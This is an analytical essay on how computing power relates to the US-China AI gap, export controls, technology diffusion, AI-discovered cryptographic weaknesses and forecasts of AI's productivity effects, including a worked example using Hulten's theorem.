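Since 2023, every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, covers a Mozilla report that found the same gap for Chinese open models.

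Such a short delay is possible even if compute matters, because a follower soon reaches the leader's present position when everything improves quickly. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China. The method used to estimate the date of parity with human brains also gives the length of the delay. If only the number of chips grew, tripling each year, a sevenfold gap would mean a delay of 21 months. If algorithmic efficiency also grows sixfold a year, effective compute grows 18-fold and the delay falls to eight months, close to the seven that Epoch AI observed. The agreement is partly luck, because developers don't spend a fixed share of their chips on training. The calculation also assumes that Chinese developers learn new methods as soon as American ones do.

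Chinese developers have also benefited from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one and so gains from compute that somebody else paid for. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that efforts by OpenAI and Anthropic to prevent this have slowed Chinese companies. The Chinese developer Z.AI had planned to release a model with about 3 trillion weights in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because of these safeguards. Instead it released a model a quarter of that size. Z.AI says the smaller model's new design lets it match models of two to three trillion weights. If Z.AI is right, the better design made up for much of the difference in size.

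Small gaps in average scores can also hide large ones in particular abilities. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7 per cent apart (Caixin Global, 2026). Three months later, American and British government institutes tested the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (NIST, 2026). It scored 32.2 per cent overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026), a gap that would matter more to an intelligence agency than the one in average scores.

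### What a shortage of chips does

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, runs one of the country's biggest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the site's compute from satellite images and Huawei's sales records. The size and number of the rooftop cooling units show how much heat the units can remove, and therefore how much power the chips can draw. The sales records suggest which chips are inside. The paper estimates that the site has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the compute at the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

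Training GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 FLOP. At full speed, the same training run would take 143 days on Horinger and ten days on Colossus 2. A Chinese company could therefore train such a model, but it would have far fewer chances to correct mistakes or try something else.

China lacks chips, but it has plenty of electricity to run Huawei's less efficient ones. Horinger's computing equipment uses about 170 megawatts, or 2,100 watts per H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Nvidia's GB200 needs about 840 watts per H100e. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI expects that share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory.

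*China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its compute. Moonshot also planned to publish the model's weights, which would let other organisations run it on their own chips. The model could then spread far beyond Moonshot's data centres, though other companies would collect much of the revenue. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. This revenue gap is closer to the gap in compute than to the gap in ability, although lower prices in China probably explain some of it.

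The best test of compute's importance began on 19 November 2026, when the United States started requiring licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American computing power in data centres abroad. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. According to people familiar with the matter, it expects the interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses this access entirely. If the interval grew to a year and each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would fall another six months behind every year, and a seven-month lag would become 19 months after two years.

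This is Moonshot's expectation, and a company hurt by a rule has reason to stress the damage. The effect of the chips will also be hard to isolate, because American companies were tightening their defences against distillation at the same time. A forecaster could compare Chinese developers that relied heavily on rented chips with those that didn't. If compute matters as much as Moonshot expects, the first group's releases should slow more during 2027.

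### Jeffrey Ding's argument about diffusion

Even a lasting lead in models may not decide which country becomes more powerful. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which are useful in almost every industry. He argues that a country gains more by spreading such a technology through the rest of its economy than by inventing it first and capturing the profits of the industry that makes it, which is a common explanation of how countries rise. Spreading a technology this way takes decades and requires many people with ordinary engineering skills.

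He tests this on three industrial revolutions. France had excellent scientists in the late eighteenth century, but Britain had more mechanics who could build and adapt iron machinery. A century later, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools and standard parts across its factories and overtook Britain. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and parts of the chip industry, and many people expected its economy to overtake America's. But American firms used computers more widely, helped by universities that trained many programmers, and Japan fell back.

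A country with slightly older AI can gain more than the leading country if it uses AI more widely. Suppose the leader's AI raises productivity by 20 per cent wherever firms use it fully, but firms in only 30 per cent of the economy do. The leader's output rises by 6 per cent. If the second country's AI raises productivity by 15 per cent and firms use it fully in 60 per cent of the economy, its output rises by 9 per cent.

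On this view, America's rank of 21st in AI use is a bad sign for it. The UAE's first place doesn't make it a rival, because Ding's argument concerns states already large enough to compete for leadership. Ding has also argued that China is much weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it, so the contest between America and China may depend on which of them speeds up its rather slow adoption.

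China may have an advantage in the physical side of the economy. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) compare China with the G7 countries and their partners in eight layers of technology. They rate China dominant in raw materials and connected devices and ahead in energy, the G7 group dominant in chips, cloud computing and digital services, and the two level in AI models. A country that makes most of the world's connected devices has a ready way to put AI into factories and homes.

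Three historical cases can't prove a general rule, and the countries differed in many other ways. The lag between invention and widespread use may also be shorter this time, leaving a follower less time to overtake. Still, the argument fits the evidence from firms, where light use and slow reorganisation explain more of the small gains than a lack of ability does.

Spreading AI takes compute too. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about one H100e for inference per 1,150 users. Serving all 1.4 billion people in China at that rate would take 1.2 million H100e, which is within the country's estimated stock of 2 million. If agents raised compute use per person tenfold, China would need 12 million. Ding's argument weakens the link between compute and national power while people use AI mainly for chat. Once firms hand whole jobs to agents, a shortage of chips could slow diffusion as well as invention.

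### The case for export controls

Supporters of export controls think a lead in compute reinforces itself, because the country with more chips can train better models, run them for more customers and carry out more of the experiments that lead to better methods. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, concluded that if the United States sold China three million H200 chips in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

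Three million H200s have about the same peak speed as three million H100s, so the sale would raise China's stock from 2 to 5 million H100e. If the American stock stayed at 14 million, the expected delay would fall from eight months to between four and five. Actual sales have been far smaller. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the American government allowed such sales in December 2025.

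Supporters also argue that every exported chip reduces the computing power available to the United States. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) said that chip production is limiting the growth of compute. Nvidia's H200s need the same manufacturing capacity as newer, faster chips, and the Institute for Progress (IFP) concludes that the United States loses more compute from each exported H200 than China gains. This holds only while chips are scarce, because Nvidia could supply both countries if factories had spare capacity.

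Chinese models have stayed within 14 months of American ones since 2023 despite the controls. That doesn't show the controls failed, because nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them, and because smuggling, rented chips and distillation all weakened their effect. But the controls also give Chinese companies a strong reason to design their own chips and to build models that need fewer chips, as Z.AI's smaller model suggests.

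How much a lead of a few months matters depends on the kind of power at stake. Firms take years to reorganise around AI, so getting a model four months earlier would hardly change national output. But some results give an advantage to whoever has them first.

### When one result matters

In July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a serious weakness in HAWK. HAWK was a candidate American standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It was designed to resist even quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. The search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the discovery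 did no harm.

The compute involved was tiny. The Business Times quotes a rental price of $7.19 an hour for Nvidia's B300 in November 2026. At that price, $100,000 pays for about 230 of these chips for 60 hours, equivalent to roughly 580 H100e. That is one part in 35,000 of the chips sold by the end of 2025, and Horinger could have run 140 such searches at once. A forecast that scaled strategic effect with compute would have given this use almost no weight.

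Compute still mattered, because Anthropic had to develop the model before anyone could run it cheaply. The lead in chips made the ability available earlier, but after that almost any well-equipped organisation with access to the model could have paid for the search. For results like this, a country's power depends less on how many chips it has than on whether its institutions can use the best model before others have an equal one.

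A more consequential result followed on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, 2026). They had told the American government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for resisting quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026).

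Private companies therefore held knowledge that governments depend on, and decided whom to tell and when. The British agency learned of it from the American government. A country with neither a leading developer nor a close ally that has one might have learned of it only from the announcement, even if many of its people used AI.

Two companies also found such weaknesses independently, which suggests that others will. If Chinese developers follow after the average delay of seven months, they could reach the same ability around July 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to the newer standards in the first half of that year. The delay could easily be longer, because the models were unreleased and Kimi K3 was far behind in the cybersecurity test. But those few months matter far more to anyone who has to replace vulnerable systems than to a firm learning to write reports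 with AI.

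## Making a forecast that uses compute, with a worked example

Compute can supply one of the numbers in a forecast of AI's economic effect, but the forecaster has to find several others. It helps to work through them in this order:

1. Name the effect and the date. "AI will transform the economy" can never turn out wrong. "AI will have raised US total factor productivity by 5 per cent by the end of 2029" can.
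2. Take the compute that will serve users on that date, not the total. For the five leading developers, this was about 3 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025.
3. Add efficiency gains, about threefold a year by an estimate that Carollo and colleagues cite. Developers can use the gain to do more work of the same quality or to offer better models, but the same saving can't pay for both.
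4. Ask whether supply or demand limits the amount of AI work. If customers are queuing for chips, more chips mean more work. If chips sit idle, more of them change little.
5. Estimate the share of the economy's costs that goes on tasks AI can help with, how much of that work firms will use it for by the date, and how much it saves them.
6. Multiply these together and correct for weak links.
7. Run the same calculation for the present. If it doesn't give roughly today's effect, the inputs need changing.

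### Hulten's theorem

The multiplication in step 6 relies on a 1978 result by the economist Charles Hulten. To a first approximation, the gain in total factor productivity equals the affected tasks' share of all costs times the fraction by which their cost falls. The forecast therefore doesn't need to trace how the savings affect other prices. If bookkeeping makes up 10 per cent of costs and AI cuts that cost by a fifth, total costs fall by 2 per cent, so the economy can produce about 2 per cent more from the same inputs.

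The approximation works well for small savings, but for large ones it matters which number the forecaster multiplies by. Cutting a task's cost by 20 per cent makes work on it 25 per cent more productive, and those numbers are close enough. Cutting the cost by 90 per cent makes the work 900 per cent more productive, a tenfold difference between the two numbers.

The right number depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If firms need tasks in fixed proportions (σ = 0), it is the saving. If σ is 1, it is the natural logarithm of the productivity ratio. The full percentage increase in productivity is right only if σ is 2, meaning firms can easily replace one task with another. Jones and Tonetti and the studies they draw on put σ well below 1.

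### Two estimates from 2024

The best-known application of the theorem to AI is Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which first appeared in 2024. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) used the same formula with different inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
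| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs in exposed tasks | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 9.7 |

Acemoglu's first two inputs give 4.6 per cent of GDP. He multiplies this by a saving of 14.4 per cent to get his headline gain of 0.66 per cent. The table's inputs imply a slightly larger saving, 15.4 per cent. With either saving, AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth, compared with about 0.7 in Aghion and Bunel's main case. Their full range is 0.07 to 1.24 points.

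Compute affects the formula mainly through the second row. The 23 per cent there comes from a study of computer vision at the prices of the time. Aghion and Bunel conclude from the same study that the share would reach about half within ten years if computing costs fell by 22 per cent a year, and about 80 per cent if they halved every year. The slower fall in costs would roughly double the estimate, while choosing a different study of which tasks are exposed triples it.

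Aghion and Bunel checked their forecast against earlier technologies. Annual productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points when electricity spread in Europe and by 0.8 points during the American computer boom. Both figures are higher than their main estimate for AI, but the comparison assumes that AI will also cause a boom.

### What newer evidence has changed

The time saved now looks larger than it did in 2024. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers short professional tasks, which took about 26 minutes on average. Some worked alone, and others used one of 13 language models. Those with a model earned 81 per cent more per minute at a fixed fee per task, which implies that they needed about 45 per cent less time. On tasks that involved several steps with outside tools, the gain was only 18 cents a minute, against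 83 cents on the others, and was too uncertain to rule out no effect. But participants had only a chat window, and agents have improved a great deal since.

Merali then put these results into Acemoglu's formula and got a gain of 20 per cent over ten years. But he entered a productivity increase of 175 per cent, his projection for the middle of the decade, where the formula uses a saving. That increase corresponds to a saving of 64 per cent, which lowers the gain to 7.2 per cent. He also left out the share of tasks where using AI is profitable. If that share is half, the gain is 3.6 per cent.

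Anthropic used 100,000 real conversations with its model Claude to work out how much time AI might save. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and the estimated saving averaged 80 per cent. If the whole US economy took up the same uses over ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year. This leaves out the time people spend checking and finishing the work outside the chat. Controlled trials have found smaller savings of 56, 40, 26 and 14 per cent, and in some cases a loss.

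In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) reworked the estimate with a larger sample and showed how much it depends on its assumptions.

| Assumption | Extra growth in US labour productivity, points a year |
|---|---|
| As in the first estimate | 1.8 |
| Counting only the share of tasks where Claude succeeds | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| σ of 0.5 between the tasks in a job | 0.7 to 0.9 |
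| Both of these corrections | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| σ of 1.5 | 2.2 to 2.6 |
| Including tasks that appear as few as 15 times in a million conversations | About 5 |

The highest result is about eight times the lowest, and the models are the same in every row.

The evidence on exposure has also changed. In Anthropic's data, 49 per cent of occupations now show AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, up from 36 per cent in an earlier report. The 23 per cent figure is probably too low for office work, since language models have become much cheaper. The adoption input has been disappointing, because although most firms use AI, executives credit it with a productivity gain of only 0.3 to 0.5 per cent over three years.

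### One rise in compute, three results

Suppose we want to forecast how much AI will raise US total factor productivity by the end of 2029. Even if spending on chips and data centres stays at $1 trillion a year, the stock of AI chips passes 200 million H100e during 2029, ten times its level at the end of 2025. All three cases below therefore assume a tenfold rise. The compute that serves users also grows tenfold if its share of the total stays the same.

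With a saving of 45 per cent and a labour share of 57 per cent, a gain of 0.3 to 0.5 per cent means that firms now get the full saving on only 1 to 2 per cent of all work. American employees use AI for 4.5 per cent of their working hours, so much of this use seems to save little, or the time it saves doesn't turn into output.

Among Merali's consultants, analysts and managers, ten times as much training compute was associated with about 6 per cent less time per task, and better algorithms cut the time by roughly another 3.5 per cent a year. If the largest training runs also grow tenfold by 2029, the two effects together would raise the time saved per task from 45 to 55 per cent. The estimate for compute is imprecise. If compute had no effect, a link at least this strong would still appear by chance about three times in ten.

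The three cases use this same saving and differ in everything else.

| | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute | 10× | 10× | 10× |
| Saving where firms use AI fully | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Share of work AI can help with | 20% | 50% | 68% |
| Share of that work where firms use it fully | 25% | 40% | 80% |
| Affected tasks' share of all costs (s) | 2.9% | 11.4% | 31% |
| σ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
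| Productivity gain by the end of 2029 | 1.8% | 8% | 28% |

The last row comes from the weak-link formula, adapted to tasks that become cheaper instead of free. If c is the saving, output rises by a factor of

(1 − s + s(1 − c)^(1−σ))^(−1/(1−σ))

When σ is exactly 1, the factor is (1 − c)^(−s). The formula assumes that workers whose tasks shrink move to other work. If they don't move, the narrow gain falls to about 1 per cent and the middle one to 6.7 per cent. Multiplying the cost share by the saving gives 1.6, 6 and 17 per cent for the narrow, middle and wide cases, which is nearly right for the narrow case and far too low for the wide one.

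Compute grows tenfold in all three cases, so it can't explain why the highest result is sixteen times the lowest. Without that growth, the gains would be 1.7, 7.4 and 26 per cent. In an earlier experiment with 300 translators, ten times the compute made them 12.3 per cent faster (Merali 2024, also titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*). Using that figure roughly doubles compute's contribution, but the middle case still reaches only 8.4 per cent.

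In the wide case, firms would have to get the full saving on 54 per cent of all work, some 30 to 50 times as much work as today. Ten times as many chips would be enough only if algorithms also became three to five times as efficient, which would take at most eighteen months if efficiency triples each year. Demand is therefore more likely than computing capacity to be the limit by 2029, unless each task comes to need far more computation than it does now.

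σ matters less here than one might expect. At a σ of 0.3, the wide gain would be 23 per cent instead of 28. Weak links hold output back much more when the saving is very large. If AI cut the cost of the same tasks by 95 per cent, output would rise by 153 per cent at a σ of 1 and by 57 per cent at a σ of 0.3.

A possible objection is that the example counts only the gains from making people faster, while more compute may also widen what AI can do alone. Merali's results give this some support. When the models answered without human help, a tenfold increase in training compute raised their grades by half a point on a seven-point scale, and the best models scored above 6, compared with 3.5 for people working alone. When people used the models, the grade stayed at about 4.35 however good the model was, because people made the best answers worse. Firms that let models finish the work could therefore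 gain more from compute than in the example.

The forecaster can include this by letting the share of tasks depend on compute. In the earlier example based on *GATE*, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 22.5 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do. Adding that to the middle case raises the gain from 8 to 12 per cent, which is substantial but much smaller than the differences between the cases. Compute would matter most if it also raised adoption, for example by making models reliable enough to need no checking, but that link has the least evidence.

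### Revenue, hours, tokens and task length

Other indicators are closer to the effect than compute is, and a forecaster can use them to correct the inputs as time passes.

| Indicator | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Capacity that will exist years ahead | Whether anyone uses it well |
| AI companies' revenue | What customers think AI is worth paying for | Free use, and value above the price |
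| Hours of use | How far AI has entered ordinary work | Agents that run unattended, and whether the hours help |
| Tokens processed | The volume of work, including work by agents | Whether the text is any use |
| Length of task completed | What models can do | Whether firms let them do it |

An AI company's revenue can grow much faster than compute. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The world's stock of AI chips takes about a year to triple. Someone tracking only chips would have missed how quickly businesses were adopting coding agents.

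But revenue is a poor guide to the longer run. Had that pace continued for two more quarters, annualised revenue would have exceeded $300 billion by the end of September. Instead, Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion at a yearly rate, while growth slowed and the company returned to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Annualised figures also exceed actual revenue when a company is growing, because they scale the latest period's sales up to a full year. Company documents reported by Fortune (2026) show first-quarter revenue of $4.73 billion, which is only $19 billion a year. Fortune also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI may calculate their annualised revenue differently. And a customer who switches from one company to the other adds to the new provider's revenue without changing anything else in the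 economy.

Hours of use can fall while token use rises. A firm that replaces ten employees' chat sessions with one agent running overnight will record fewer hours and many more tokens. Tokens also rise when an agent has to search through badly kept files, but those extra tokens bring no benefit.

The length of task that a model can complete is the most direct of these ability measures, but it depends heavily on who picks the tasks. Appel and colleagues found that Claude succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person 3.5 hours when companies called it from their own software. In ordinary chats, the trend pointed to 19 hours. In METR's tests of software tasks, the figure was about two hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model of the same period. People who choose their own tasks avoid those they expect the model to fail, and in a chat they can correct it as it works.

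These measures don't share a scale with each other or with economic value. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that no measure of AI has a unit that always stands for the same improvement, in the way that one degree Celsius is always the same amount of extra heat. The speed-up of 2024, for example, was 90 per cent on Epoch AI's capabilities index but 40 per cent on METR's measure, so neither reliably shows how large it was. Going from two-hour to four-hour tasks might matter less to an employer than going from 90 to 99 per cent reliability on ten-minute tasks.

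### Signs that a compute forecast has gone wrong

Forecasters can check for most of these every few months, well before national productivity figures settle the matter.

- The stock of chips misses its path. The projection used in the example has 53 million H100e at the end of 2026.
- Rental prices for chips fall by much more than a quarter in a year. A fall of about that size is normal, because each dollar buys roughly 30 per cent more compute every year. A steeper one suggests that demand has become the limit.
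- Developers move compute from serving customers to research. This may help later models, but it lowers the effect at an early date.
- Hours of use level off while the number of chips keeps growing.
- AI companies' revenue keeps rising, but their customers report no larger gains in productivity. Firms may then be using AI on tasks that were not holding them back.
- Revenue or use grows several times faster than compute. The forecast is then probably too low, and the forecaster should look at ability and efficiency before adding more chips.
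- The forecast gives the same answer whatever the forecaster assumes about adoption. In that case it is a forecast of how many chips there will be.
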